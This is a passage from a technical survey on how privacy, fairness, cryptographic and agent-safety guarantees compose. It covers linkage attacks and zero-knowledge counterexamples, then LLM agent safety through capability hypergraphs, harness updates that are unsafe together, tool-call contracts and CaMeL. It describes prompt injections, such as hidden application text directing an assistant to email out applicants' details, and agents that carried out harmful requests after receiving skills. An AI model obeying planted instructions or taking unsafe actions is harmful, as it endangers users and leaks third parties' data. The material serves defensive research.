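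| Employers that share a score | Fresh randomness | One result determines several decisions |
| Loans that affect later loans | Same comparison | The first decision changes how similar two people are |
| Staged selection | Every output | The guarantee omits who else was selected |

Staged selection is the least obvious case to diagnose. In the earlier example with ten fixed teams, the hiring stage looked fair because it gave everyone the same chance of selection, but it passed a whole team to the manager. A member of team 7 had a 0.1 chance of arriving as part of team 7, while everyone else had none. A guarantee covering the whole output would have exposed this difference before anyone assigned a score.

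Multiplicative fairness composes better under AND and OR, but it covers only acceptances. If a bank approves two applicants with probabilities 0.99 and 0.90, the ratio is 1.1, but their chances of rejection are 0.01 and 0.10. If the bank sends every rejected applicant to a fraud investigator, the second applicant is ten times as likely to be investigated. A rule that acts on rejections therefore needs a separate guarantee.

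Group fairness fails the any-observer condition. In the earlier example, groups A and B both had an average chance of 0.75, but half of group A had a chance of 0.5 and the other half always succeeded. Anyone in group A who fails the first time must belong to the half with a 0.5 chance. On a second attempt, people who failed once have a 0.5 chance in group A and a 0.75 chance in group B, so parity no longer holds once the first result is known.

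### k-anonymity and a second hospital

A table is k-anonymous if each row shares its non-sensitive values, such as age band and postcode area, with at least k − 1 other rows. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives an example in which two such tables together reveal a diagnosis.

Alice's employer knows that she is 28, where she lives, and that she recently visited two hospitals. Her details match four rows in the first hospital's table, which list AIDS, heart disease and viral infection, and six rows in the second's, which list AIDS, tuberculosis, flu and cancer. Only AIDS appears in both lists, so the employer learns her diagnosis.

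This attack works because the tables publish exact diagnoses and let the employer find Alice's group. k-anonymity covers only the columns that identify people, so it fails the every-output condition. It also fails the any-observer condition, because each hospital assumed that nobody holds the other's table. The two values of k, 4 and 6, do not determine whether one diagnosis or several remain possible after someone compares the lists.

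Ganta and colleagues tested the attack on two census databases. From each one they drew two samples that had 5,000 people in common, anonymised the samples separately with k = 5, and treated occupation as the secret. Comparing the samples revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the people in both samples for one database and about 60% for the other. It narrowed the choice to four occupations or fewer for over 60% and about 95%, respectively. These figures assume that an attacker can always find a person's group. For one anonymisation method, a simple rule found the right group about 70% of the time.

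Stricter versions of k-anonymity did not solve the problem. One version, ℓ-diversity, requires each group to have a varied list of sensitive values, but two varied lists may have only one value in common. With k = 10 in the larger database, ℓ-diversity increased the average group size from 45 people to about 450, and a related method, t-closeness, increased it to nearly 1,300. Both made the data less useful, and the attack still succeeded for a considerable share of people.

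Differential privacy withstands the second table. Suppose the employer knows every other record and is comparing two possible diagnoses for Alice. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the output under one diagnosis / its probability under the other).

The other hospital's table can change the old odds, but the final ratio is still between e^−ε and e^ε. That table may reveal a lot by itself, but it cannot increase what the private release adds. Ganta and colleagues extended this kind of guarantee to (ε, δ)-differential privacy, with some change in the parameters.

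### Zero-knowledge proofs run twice

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers show that nothing else is revealed by using a simulator, a program that imitates the conversation without access to the prover's knowledge. If no efficient program can distinguish the imitation from the real conversation, the verifier could have produced an equivalent conversation alone, and so has learned nothing useful beyond the fact that the statement is true.

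The original definition does not survive even two runs in sequence, as Goldreich and Krawczyk, in *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, proved. Their counterexample uses a special set of strings. A random member of the set looks like any other random string, and no efficient program can find a member. The protocol has two steps:

1. The verifier sends a random string.
2. If the string belongs to the set, the prover replies with a secret that the verifier could not compute. Otherwise, the prover sends a random member of the set.

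In a single run, the verifier has almost no chance of sending a member, and it receives a reply that looks like random text. In a second run, a cheating verifier sends back the member it received in the first run and obtains the secret. The original definition failed the any-observer condition because it required the simulator to work only for a verifier with no outside information.

Cryptographers repaired the definition by requiring simulation for verifiers who start with any additional information. Goldreich and Oren proved that this version survives repetition in sequence. But Goldreich and Krawczyk showed that it can fail when two protocols run at the same time. Their second counterexample uses a large collection of numbered sets, each with the same two properties as before:

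1. In protocol 1, the prover names a random set.
2. In protocol 2, the verifier may name any set. A cheating verifier names the one from protocol 1.
3. The prover in protocol 2 replies with a member of that set.
4. The verifier sends this member to the prover in protocol 1, which replies with the secret.

Both protocols are safe alone, Protocol 1 because the verifier cannot find a member of a randomly chosen set and Protocol 2 because its reply looks random. The repaired definition accounts for information the verifier holds before the run, but the harmful information arrives during the run. Interleaving causes no such problem for differential privacy, because its guarantee covers every strategy for choosing questions and does not depend on what an observer can compute.

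This limitation matters because a standard three-message proof may catch a cheating prover only half the time. Twenty repetitions reduce the chance of cheating successfully to about one in a million, and running them in parallel keeps the number of messages at three. Goldreich and Krawczyk proved that the usual simulation method, which treats the verifier as a black box, cannot show that such a three-message proof is zero-knowledge unless the underlying problem is easy. Longer protocols avoid this barrier, and five-message proofs exist for some of the same problems.

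### Components that share hidden randomness

Two releases that each reveal nothing about a secret can reveal it completely when combined. Let b be a secret bit and r a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1. One component publishes r. The other publishes r if b = 0 and the opposite of r if b = 1. Each output alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of b, so each component has ε = 0. Someone who sees both outputs can learn b by checking whether they match.

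Connecting components can create this kind of sharing even if they make their random choices separately. The best-known example concerns noninterference, a computer security requirement that secret inputs not affect what public users see. For systems that make random choices, a common version requires every public output to remain possible whatever the secret inputs.

In the late 1980s, Daryl McCullough described two components that each satisfy this requirement on their own but fail it when connected. Each component receives secret messages, sends out a random number of secret messages, and then publicly announces whether the total sent and received is odd or even. A public user does not know how many messages the component sent, so the announcement reveals nothing about how many it received.

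Now suppose each component sends its secret messages to the other, and both stop counting at the same moment. If they exchange seven messages and the first also receives three from outside, the first counts ten and announces "even", while the second counts seven and announces "odd". Both counts include every exchanged message, so the announcements can differ only if an odd number of messages came from outside.

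A component's messages to other secret users are outputs too, but the noninterference guarantee does not cover them. McCullough proposed a stricter property, restrictiveness, that such connections preserve. In 1994 John McLean developed a general theory of which connections preserve which security properties. He found that running components side by side, or passing one component's output to the next, generally preserves these properties, but feedback generally does not. Without feedback in McCullough's example, the second component would send its messages elsewhere, and the unknown number of those messages would again hide the outside inputs.

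Differential privacy for quantum data has the same weakness. It requires that no measurement of the output distinguish neighbouring inputs too well. Alabi and Nuradha (2026), in *When Does Quantum Differential Privacy Compose?*, describe an algorithm that encodes a secret bit in a pair of entangled particles. Any measurement of one particle gives the same distribution of results for both values of the bit, so each output is perfectly private. A joint measurement identifies the bit with certainty, so the pair has no (ε, δ) guarantee for any δ below 1.

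Correlated outputs are enough to break the guarantee in both the quantum case and the coin example, and the usual privacy theorem excludes them by requiring fresh randomness. Alabi and Nuradha attribute the quantum failure to a problem specific to quantum mechanics, which is that some measurements are incompatible and have no common set of outcomes. But the coin example fails in the same way without quantum mechanics.

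The quantum guarantee composes again if independent algorithms act on separate inputs that are not entangled with each other. Alabi and Nuradha prove that for k such algorithms with δ = 0, the total ε grows roughly as √k, as in ordinary advanced composition, whatever measurement an observer makes. They also prove a basic composition theorem for δ above 0, against observers who measure one output and then choose how to measure the other. The ε values add, and the combined δ is slightly larger than the sum of the separate δ values when ε is small.

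### Security in every environment

Cryptographers can also build composition into the definition. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) defines security by comparing a protocol with an ideal service that performs the task perfectly. For a sealed-bid auction, the ideal service could be a trusted person who collects the bids and announces only the winner. The protocol is secure if it is indistinguishable from the ideal service in every environment. The environment includes all other programs, users and attackers that might interact with the protocol.

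For every attacker on the real protocol, there must be a simulator that attacks the ideal service such that no efficient environment can distinguish the two systems. The environment can exchange information with the attacker throughout the run. An earlier definition allowed this exchange only before and after the run, and some protocols that satisfied it became insecure when two copies ran at once.

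The composition theorem follows almost directly. Suppose an auction website uses the secure protocol in place of the trusted person, and someone outside can detect the replacement. The website and that outsider together form an environment that can distinguish the protocol from the ideal service, which the definition rules out.

For a website that runs many copies, the proof replaces them one at a time and adds up the chances of detecting each replacement. If each replacement changes any test's result with probability at most one in a trillion, a thousand replacements change it with probability at most one in a billion. The bound for fairness is also additive and stopped being useful after a few decisions, but this one remains useful because each replacement adds so little.

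Universal composability makes some ordinary tasks impossible without outside help. A commitment lets a sender fix a value that the receiver cannot read until the sender reveals it. In *Universally Composable Commitments*, Canetti and Fischlin showed that no two-party commitment protocol is universally composable in the plain model, where the parties have only their own computers and a way to communicate.

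When a cheating sender commits to a value, the simulator must give that value to the ideal service at once, so it has to extract the value from the sender's messages. In older proofs, the simulator could rewind the other party and try again, but it cannot rewind an environment that represents the rest of the world. In the plain model, the simulator has no other advantage over an ordinary receiver. If it could extract the value, the receiver could too, and the commitment would not keep the value hidden.

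Canetti, Kushilevitz and Lindell (2005), in *On the Limitations of Universally Composable Two-Party Computation Without Set-Up Assumptions*, extended the impossibility to most two-party calculations. When the inputs fully determine the result, the calculation can be done securely only if the result essentially depends on just one party's input. For example, two millionaires could not find out which of them is richer without revealing more than that.

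One solution is a random string that both parties trust and neither chose. In the security proof, the simulator generates the string itself and keeps a hidden key to it, which gives the simulator the advantage it lacked. With this string, protocols exist for essentially any cryptographic task. If more than two parties take part and most are honest, they do not need the string.

Adding setup brings back the problem of shared randomness, because many protocols may use the same string or long-term key. Canetti's basic theorem applies to independent copies of a protocol, so systems with shared components need an extended version of the theorem.

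The theorem also guarantees only that the composed system resembles the ideal one, which may be unfair. In the earlier advertising example, even two perfectly fair ideal advertisers would leave Beth four times as likely as Ana to see the job advertisement. Replacing them with universally composable protocols would reproduce that disparity.

### Single runs and sets of runs

A rule such as "never publish a patient's name" is much easier to compose. Clarkson and Schneider explain why in *Hyperproperties* (2010). A run is a complete record of what a system did on one occasion. The rule about names is a property of single runs, because an auditor can check each run alone. A hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of runs. Noninterference is an example, because it compares what public users see when the secret inputs differ. Differential privacy and individual fairness similarly compare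 the probabilities of outputs for different inputs.

An auditor can therefore tell from one published name in a log that the rule about names was broken, but can't tell from a published count of 412 whether the algorithm satisfies ε = 0.1, since it might have produced 412 with or without Mr. X. Even the simple survey technique takes many runs to test. Respondents answer truthfully with probability 0.525 at ε = 0.1 and 0.55 at ε = 0.2, and it takes about 1,600 answers to put these rates two standard errors apart.

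Whether a rule concerns single runs or compares several also affects what a programmer can safely change. If every run of a system obeys a rule about single runs, removing some of those runs cannot break the rule. But suppose a program publishes a random bit unrelated to a secret bit, and a programmer changes the program so that the two bits always match. Every remaining run was possible before the change, yet the program now publishes the secret.

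Rules about single runs compose when they concern what one component does. If no component ever publishes a name, whatever input it receives, then no combination of them does, because whatever a component does in the system, it could also have done alone. In the coin example, by contrast, one cannot tell from the two components' separate runs whether their coins are the same.

Rules about joint effects need more care, because components can each obey such a rule and still break it together. For example, the rule "never publish both a patient's initials and their date of birth" is broken if one component publishes the initials and another publishes the dates of birth.

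The table below has no column for fresh randomness because that depends on the system's implementation rather than on the definition. The final column covers both additive losses and the weaker claim.

| Definition | Any observer | Every output | Same comparison | Total from the parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, losses add |
| Additive individual fairness | Yes | Not in staged selection | Only within one task | Yes, but soon reaches 1 |
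| Multiplicative fairness | Yes | Acceptances only | Only within one task | Yes, under AND and OR |
| Group parity | No | Averages only | Yes | No |
| k-anonymity | No | No | Makes no comparison | No |
| Zero knowledge, original | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zero knowledge, repaired | Only for knowledge held before the run | Yes | Yes | Only in sequence |
| Noninterference with random choices | No | Public outputs only | Yes | Generally not with feedback |
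| Quantum differential privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for independent algorithms on separate inputs |
| Universal composability | Yes, throughout the run | Yes | Yes | Yes, detection chances add |

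## Judging the safety of agents built from separately tested parts

Suppose a company builds an agent that processes invoices from suppliers. The agent has 20 components, including a language model, a document reader, a memory and a payment tool. Separate teams tested the components and found that each component fails on at most 0.1% of tasks. The simplest way to judge the whole agent is to add these rates, which gives a failure rate of at most 20 × 0.1% = 2%.

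### The union bound

This sum is an example of the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. Unlike the fairness bounds for repeated decisions, the union bound does not require the events to be independent. If the 20 components failed independently, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.999^20, or 1.98%. If they all failed on the same tasks, it would be 0.1%.

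Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, tested the union bound on a system that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. Each stage returns a set of possible labels, which should omit the correct label at most 5% of the time, so the bound for the two stages together is 10%. Across six language models and two datasets, at least one stage omitted the correct label 7.3% of the time on average. On one dataset the two stages tended to fail on the same inputs, and the union bound counts those failures twice. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also adds up separate limits on a model's errors, and describes the result as valid but weaker than a joint analysis would give.

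The rates must also use the same unit. If the payment tool fails on 0.1% of calls and the agent calls it 50 times per task, the tool alone can cause failures in up to 5% of tasks.

For the sum to limit the harm that the agent causes, two conditions have to hold:

- Whenever the agent causes harm, at least one component has failed by the standard of its own test.
- Each team measured its component's failure rate on the kind of inputs the component receives inside the agent.

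### Harm without a failed component

Suppose one agent can read a company's payroll file but cannot contact outsiders, and another can email customers but cannot open the file. Neither can disclose salaries to outsiders alone, but together they can if they exchange messages. Both agents work as intended, so their failure rates are zero. The union bound, which adds these rates, is therefore also zero despite the risk of a leak.

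*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes such cases with a capability hypergraph, which is a set of capabilities and a list of rules for combining them. A rule S → T means that once every capability in S is available, those in T become available too. Unlike an edge in an ordinary graph, which links only two capabilities, a rule can require several capabilities at once.

The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), contains everything that the rules make reachable from A:

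1. Start with the capabilities in A.
2. Find every rule whose requirements are all present, and add its results.
3. Repeat until no rule adds anything new.

A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability. In the payroll example, let u1 be reading the file, u2 emailing outsiders and f disclosing salaries. The only rule is {u1, u2} → {f}, and f is forbidden. Then

cl({u1}) = {u1}, cl({u2}) = {u2}, but cl({u1, u2}) = {u1, u2, f}.

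This example proves Spera's theorem that safety in this sense is not closed under composition, meaning that combining two safe sets can produce an unsafe one. Safety can also fail without any warning sign, because the two agents' separate closures do not show that the pair can reach f.

The failure depends on rules that need more than one capability at once. If every rule needed only one, anything the two agents could reach together would trace back through a chain of rules to a single starting capability, and the agent with that capability could reach it alone.

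The forbidden result can be several steps away from the combination that makes it possible. In Spera's example of a travel-booking system, understanding a customer's request unlocks flight search, hotel search and a visa check. The two searches and the customer's profile together unlock price comparison. Price comparison and the visa check then unlock flight booking. Suppose the operator forbids the system to book flights without approval. An agent that only understands requests cannot book a flight, and neither can one that only holds customer profiles, but together they can book one in three steps.

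### How much the theorem adds

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old. Logicians, computer scientists and security researchers had long known that combined permissions or rules can have consequences that none has alone. The earlier rule against publishing both a patient's initials and date of birth fails in the same way. In *Capability Safety as Datalog*, Spera (2026) proves that capability hypergraphs are equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a language of logical rules for databases. Designers can therefore use existing Datalog methods, for example to update a safety check after a small change without starting again.

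Spera also looked for joint requirements in 900 records of multi-step tool use from two public collections, and found at least one in 42.6% of the records. The structure is therefore common, but the count doesn't show how often it leads to harm. For example, booking a flight after both a price comparison and a visa check is a joint requirement, but it is usually harmless. An automated rule identified the requirements in one of the collections, and counts for two more collections are still pending.

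Two of the paper's other theorems are wrong, although neither affects the main result. One states that capabilities have diminishing returns, so that adding a capability to a larger set never unlocks more than adding it to a smaller one. The payroll example contradicts this, because adding email access to an empty set gains one capability, while adding it to payroll access gains two, email and disclosure.

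The other concerns combinations that are unsafe but become safe if any one capability is removed. Recognising such a combination is quick, although Spera classes the task as computationally intractable. A checker needs only the closure of the whole combination and of each version with one capability missing, which for 20 capabilities means 21 quick calculations. Listing every such combination can be slow, because there may be exponentially many.

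Computing a closure is fast, taking time proportional to the total length of the rules. But the designer has to know the rules. If nobody has written down that payroll access and email together allow disclosure, the check will pass the pair as safe. Spera leaves open how many records a program would need to learn the rules reliably.

A closure also shows what agents could do, whether or not they ever do it. An office assistant that can read files and send email is unsafe by this standard if any of the files are confidential, even if it has never disclosed one. The standard suits permissions that an operator can withhold, but it is too strict for judging how often a useful agent causes harm.

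### Certificates for single agents

If a company keeps a list of approved agents and allows any two of them to work together, the list cannot be right about every pair. Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove this in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* by constructing agents that are all safe alone, but whose safety in a pair depends on the partner. For example, agent A1 is safe with B2, and A2 is safe with B1, but A1 is unsafe with B1. A list that allows both safe pairs must contain all four agents, so it also allows the unsafe pair.

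The proof requires the list to accept every safe pair and reject every unsafe one, but a list that also rejects some safe pairs can still guarantee safety. In the model Franco and Gershenson use, harm occurs only when an agent asks a computer to run a dangerous program, so a list of agents that never run programs would be safe, though not very useful.

The alternative is to check the whole system as if it were one large agent. This is possible in principle if memory and running time are limited, but the number of joint states grows very quickly as agents are added: three agents with 1,000 possible states each have a billion joint states. Franco and Gershenson also prove that in the worst case even a single agent can be impractical to check completely. They conclude that nobody can fully verify safety in general, which does not rule out safe agents. An agent with a narrow task and few tools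 may be much easier to check than the worst case.

### Failure rates measured on the wrong inputs

Even if every harm involves a component failure, the measured failure rates may be too low. Suppose the company tests its document reader on 10,000 invoices, 50 of them handwritten. The reader misreads 10 of the handwritten invoices and no others, so its failure rate is 0.1%. In the finished agent, an earlier component handles the typed invoices and passes on only the handwritten ones. The reader now fails on 20% of its inputs, and the union bound for the agent rises from 2% to 21.9%.

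A limit on ratios, like the one in differential privacy, would control this error. If no input is more than c times as common inside the agent as in the test, the component's failure rate inside the agent is at most c times the measured rate. Handwritten invoices went from 0.5% of inputs to 100%, so c is 200 and the failure rate is at most 200 × 0.1% = 20%. But if the agent receives a kind of input that the test did not include, no finite c exists.

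In an extreme case, Li applied classifiers calibrated on one network's traffic to traffic from another, and in all 12 tests their label sets never included the correct label. In one test, the model's top answer was still right 78% of the time. The models had become less confident, so even correct labels fell below the threshold set on the original data. Most of the sets were therefore empty, which an operator would at least notice.

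A new component can also change how an existing one behaves. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave agents skills, which are written instructions for ordinary tasks, and then made harmful requests that the agents should have refused. For example, one agent refused to put a phone in a microwave when it had no skills, but with them it switched the microwave on despite recognising the danger.

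Across five models and three sets of tests, the skills raised success on legitimate tasks by an average of 10.3 percentage points. They also raised the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe action by 10.3 points. With the Qwen3-30B model, 50 of 151 previously safe runs became unsafe, while only 11 of 165 unsafe runs became safe. Skills relevant to the request led to unsafe actions 53.4% of the time, against 39.1% for unrelated text of the same length, so longer prompts were not the main cause. A team that measured the model's failure rate without skills would therefore have underestimated its rate in an agent that uses them.

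Failure rates are hard to estimate even when the components stay the same. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose adding up the failure rates of an agent's three layers of safety checks, much as the union bound does. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to estimate these rates from records of agents at work, where one step affects the next, or how to keep the estimates valid as conditions change.

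### Safe updates that are unsafe together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of separately approved parts in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*. They studied agents that improve by updating their own memory, prompts, skills and tools while the underlying language model stays the same. In one of their examples, a prompt update adds Bob to a group of authorised people, and a memory update adds a bank account to those the group may use. Neither update alone gives Bob access to the account, but the two together do.

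For each pair of updates to different components, the researchers ran the same request in four versions of the agent:

- with neither update;
- with only one of them;
- with only the other;
- with both.

They kept a pair only if the agent was safe in the first three versions and could still do its task with each update alone. They counted a failure if the agent broke a safety rule when it had both updates, and they checked its tool calls and other actions for evidence that the combination was responsible. None of the updates came from an attacker. They also tested sets of three updates, which they kept only if all seven versions with fewer updates were acceptable.

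| Test environment | Updates combined | Combinations kept | Unsafe together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 2 | 157 | 22 (14.0%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 2 | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |
| AgentDojo (banking) | 3 | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 3 | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

Testing single updates did not predict these violations because each update ran with the old versions of the other components. Even testing every pair would have missed the failures in the last two rows. Ten versions each of the memory, prompts and tools give 300 pairs and 1,000 sets of three combining different components, and each new version of one component adds 120 combinations.

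The percentages do not estimate how often deployed agents fail, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues do not claim they do. All the experiments used one language model, Qwen3-32B. The AgentDojo pairs came from 60 versions of a single refund task, and each pair combined the same new tool with one of ten other updates, so the 22 failures may have only a few causes. The Agent-SafetyBench test included only 11 pairs, so its result is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 52%.

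Chance could also explain the result, because a language model can behave differently each time it runs. If an agent with a new tool misused it in a random 1.5% of runs, regardless of the other update, about 19 of the 1,243 Agent Security Bench pairs would pass the earlier tests and fail the joint one. That is the number the researchers observed. Their inspection of the agents' actions makes chance a less likely explanation. Running all four versions many times would give a clearer answer, but the paper doesn't report any repeated runs.

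### What component tests still contribute

Component tests remain useful even though they cannot guarantee that the whole agent is safe. In any run that causes harm, either some component fails or none does, so

Pr[harm] ≤ (sum of the component failure rates) + Pr[harm with no component failure].

Component tests on realistic inputs can limit the first term. System tests then need to detect only harm that occurs while every component passes.

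Testing parts first also removes bad ones early. In the Agent Security Bench experiment, preliminary runs ruled out 61 of 235 update packages because the agent misused the new tool or could not complete its task properly. This cut the number of combinations to run from 1,780 to 1,362. Of the combinations that met all the conditions for the main comparison, 98.5% were safe.

Proving a limit on one particular system's harm rate takes far more component tests than full runs. About 150 full runs without harm give 95% confidence that an agent's harm rate is below 2%. Reaching the same limit through its 20 components requires showing that each has a failure rate below 0.1%. Because the chances of error in these 20 claims add up, each claim needs 99.75% confidence, which takes about 6,000 tests without a failure, or 120,000 in total. These tests may still cost less than 150 full runs if a computer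 can run them automatically. Their results can also be reused for other systems where the inputs are similar, while the result of the full runs applies only to the version tested.

Li found a similar advantage in direct measurement. With large enough samples, measuring how often either stage failed gave a limit 13.7% below the union bound. Combining separate certificates for the two stages with an estimate of their overlap improved on the union bound by only 0.6%.

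*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that organisations deploying several agents test for behaviour that emerges from their interaction, even if each agent has passed its own evaluation. The experiments on groups of language models that assess loans and job applicants support doing the same for fairness. But system tests can miss failures too, because they reveal only the interactions that happen during the test. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues re-evaluated the whole agent after its updates, 6 of the 22 unsafe AgentDojo pairs still got through. Checking every action while the agent was running let only one through, but added 104 seconds to each task.

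Knowing what each component can do can help a company decide which combinations to test first. Twenty components form 190 pairs. If three of them can read confidential data and four others can send messages outside the company, only 12 pairs directly combine the two abilities. Testing those 12 first is a sensible use of limited time, though it would not find harms that require three components or that nobody had thought of.

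## Designing systems whose guarantees follow from their parts

Suppose a hospital builds an assistant for hiring nurses from three agents. A screener reads 500 applications and passes on 50, a ranker puts those in order, and a scheduler invites the top ten to interview. The ranker can also consult past employees' records to learn which qualifications predicted success. Testing each agent separately can miss failures that arise between them, so the hospital would prefer a design that rules some failures out. It makes sense to start with a guarantee that already composes, such as differential privacy, and to leave checks on the finished output until last, because they prove the least.

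### Limiting privacy loss at the boundary

The hospital can put the employee records behind a query tool that adds noise to every answer and stops when a privacy filter's budget runs out. Whatever the agents do with the answers is then post-processing, so a budget of ε = 1 limits the total privacy loss even if an applicant tricks the ranker into repeating everything it has learned. This guarantee assumes that the agents have no other route to the records. The noise also makes the ranker's statistics less accurate. The guarantee does not protect current applicants, because a useful ranker has to respond strongly to what is in their applications.

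An agent's behaviour can also reveal a secret. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, studied an agent that bargains for a buyer with a private budget. Without noise, its offers rise along a fixed curve and reach the full budget in the last round, so the other side can work out the budget from the curve. Rani adds Gaussian noise to each offer and reduces it as the talks go on, so that the late offers stay sensible. In round t of T, the standard deviation is

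σ_t = σ_max × (1 − t/T)^β,

where β sets how fast the noise falls. Each round has a privacy loss of Δ/σ_t, where Δ is the largest difference between budgets that the guarantee should hide, and the total is the sum over rounds.

In the last round σ_t is zero, so the loss is infinite. Rani suggests advanced composition as a remedy, but no composition theorem can make an infinite loss finite. The experiments use three rounds and keep σ_t at 0.05 or more, with σ_max = 0.25, Δ = 1 and budgets on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss is then 1/0.05 = 20 in the last round and at least 1/0.25 = 4 in each of the other two. The total is at least 28, which gives a factor of at least e^28, or more than a trillion.

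Even that total is too low, although Rani calls the formula conservative. The formula treats Δ/σ_t as ε, but for Gaussian noise this ratio is the Gaussian privacy parameter μ. A release with μ = 20 has an ε of about 290 at δ = 10^-6. In the last round, the lowest and highest budgets lead to offers 20 standard deviations apart, so anyone who saw an offer could tell which of the two budgets produced it.

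The experiments have another leak. The agent caps its offers at its true budget, and its planned offer in the last round equals that budget. Half the time, the noise would push this offer above the budget, so the cap reduces it to exactly the budget. Rani's privacy theorem assumes that the cap is public, so it does not cover the version in the experiments.

In 3,000 simulated negotiations, the noise did make the budget harder to guess. Attackers guessed it to within 5% of the range in 82–83% of cases without noise and in 32–40% with it, against about 10% for blind guessing. The noise also lowered the share of successful negotiations from 97.0% to 90.4%. These results are evidence about the attackers Rani tried, and the formal total provides almost no assurance beyond them.

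Adding noise only once would give a meaningful guarantee. Suppose budgets run from $2,000 to $8,000, as in the simulations, and the buyer wants to hide differences of up to $300. The agent draws one noisy budget, with a standard deviation of $300, and bases every later decision on it, including when to stop. The whole negotiation has μ = 1, or ε of about 4.9 at δ = 10^-6, however many rounds it lasts. The agent can no longer check offers against the true budget, so it might overspend. If it sets its spending limit $600 below the noisy budget, the limit will exceed the true budget only about 2% of the time, but the agent will also turn down some deals the buyer could afford.

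### Contracts between components

Differential privacy covers one kind of harm. For other requirements, engineers can write an assume-guarantee contract for each component: if its inputs satisfy a condition A, its outputs must satisfy a condition G. Two contracts fit together when the first component's G implies the second one's A. For the nursing job, they might be:

- Screener: if applications are of a kind it can read reliably, it writes "licensed" only for people who hold a nursing licence.
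- Ranker: if "licensed" is always correct, everyone in its top ten holds a licence.

Together, these contracts imply that everyone invited holds a licence. Either team can replace its model without consulting the other, as long as the new version still meets its contract. Robust cohort selection works similarly, with the declared family of scoring rules as its assumption.

A simple program can enforce the ranker's contract by removing anyone not marked "licensed". The screener's contract is much harder to enforce, because a language model might mark an applicant as licensed when she wrote only that her registration "is being finalised". Checking the record alone would not reveal the mistake. The screener's own assumption is hard even to state, because no one knows how to describe the set of applications that a language model reads reliably.

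Bensalem and colleagues therefore attach probabilities to contracts. If the screener marks everyone correctly in 99% of hiring rounds, and the ranker fulfils its contract in 98% of those, both contracts hold in 0.99 × 0.98 = 97.0% of rounds. The calculation does not require the two successes to be independent, but the 98% must be measured in rounds where the screener succeeded, and the hospital must measure both rates again whenever it changes a model. Bensalem and colleagues would also like contracts in which a slightly violated assumption weakens the guarantee only slightly. That requires a numerical distance between meanings, which nobody has for the plans that language models write.

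Contracts work better when they concern tool calls, which a program can inspect exactly. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) translates rules into small automata that check each call before it runs. A rule might require approval before any refund and limit refunds to $42. If the agent proposes a refund of $50, the checker blocks it and returns the reason to the agent.

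They tested this on customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. "Safety" is the share of forbidden tasks the system blocked, and "success" is the share of permitted tasks it completed.

| Method | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| Contracts on tool calls | 90% | 98% |

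With a weaker model, safety fell to 45% when the rules were in the prompt but stayed at 98% with contracts. The method covers only rules that a program can check from observable details, such as tool names, arguments, order and counts. It can stop the scheduler from sending an invitation before a manager approves it, but cannot determine whether the manager approved the right person. Xiao and colleagues check each contract separately and describe their work as a first step toward composing contracts for agents.

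A chain of agents needs further conditions. *CONTINUITY* (2026) lists five that are together sufficient for its contracts to compose. One is that no component may gain authority without a separate grant. Another is that a tool must carry out exactly the action that the checker approved. If the scheduler gets approval to invite Ana and then changes the email address, the approval no longer applies.

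*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) allows more complicated rules by requiring the agent to supply a formal proof with each tool call. In the paper's example, a travel agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees, and must prove that each booking keeps the total within the limit. A small program checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is valid. As with universal composability, the guarantee holds against any adversary, which here includes a malicious agent. It assumes that the formal models of the tools are accurate and that the agent has no other way to act. Someone has to write the contract in a formal language, and finding a proof may take a lot of computation.

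Some clauses depend on judgement, such as whether a hotel suits a family. For these clauses, the parties choose a model and a prompt in advance and agree to treat the model's rating as the truth. The proof shows that this model gave the hotel at least 7 out of 10, but the family may still dislike it. A hiring contract that required "suitable" candidates would have the same weakness.

### Restricting what can flow where

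An application might contain hidden text telling the assistant to email out the other applicants' details. This is a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker plants in data the agent reads. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, limits the damage by separating planning from reading:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program for the task.
2. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the applications and returns values such as a score or a date.
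3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and permitted recipients.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels on the call's inputs.

The planning model never reads the applications, so hidden text in them cannot add a step to the program, whatever it does to the second model. The labels can also stop one applicant's details from reaching another. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) treats a combined value as being as secret as its most secret input and only as trustworthy as its least trusted one, so a summary of an untrusted application remains untrusted.

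Fixing the program does not make the data it processes reliable. If the program invites everyone who scores above 7, an applicant who persuades the second model to return a 10 gets an interview without breaking any rule. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues found this weakness in agents that operate a computer through its screen. A fake cookie notice could steer such an agent into a harmful branch of its approved plan. Their version of CaMeL kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models run without its isolation.

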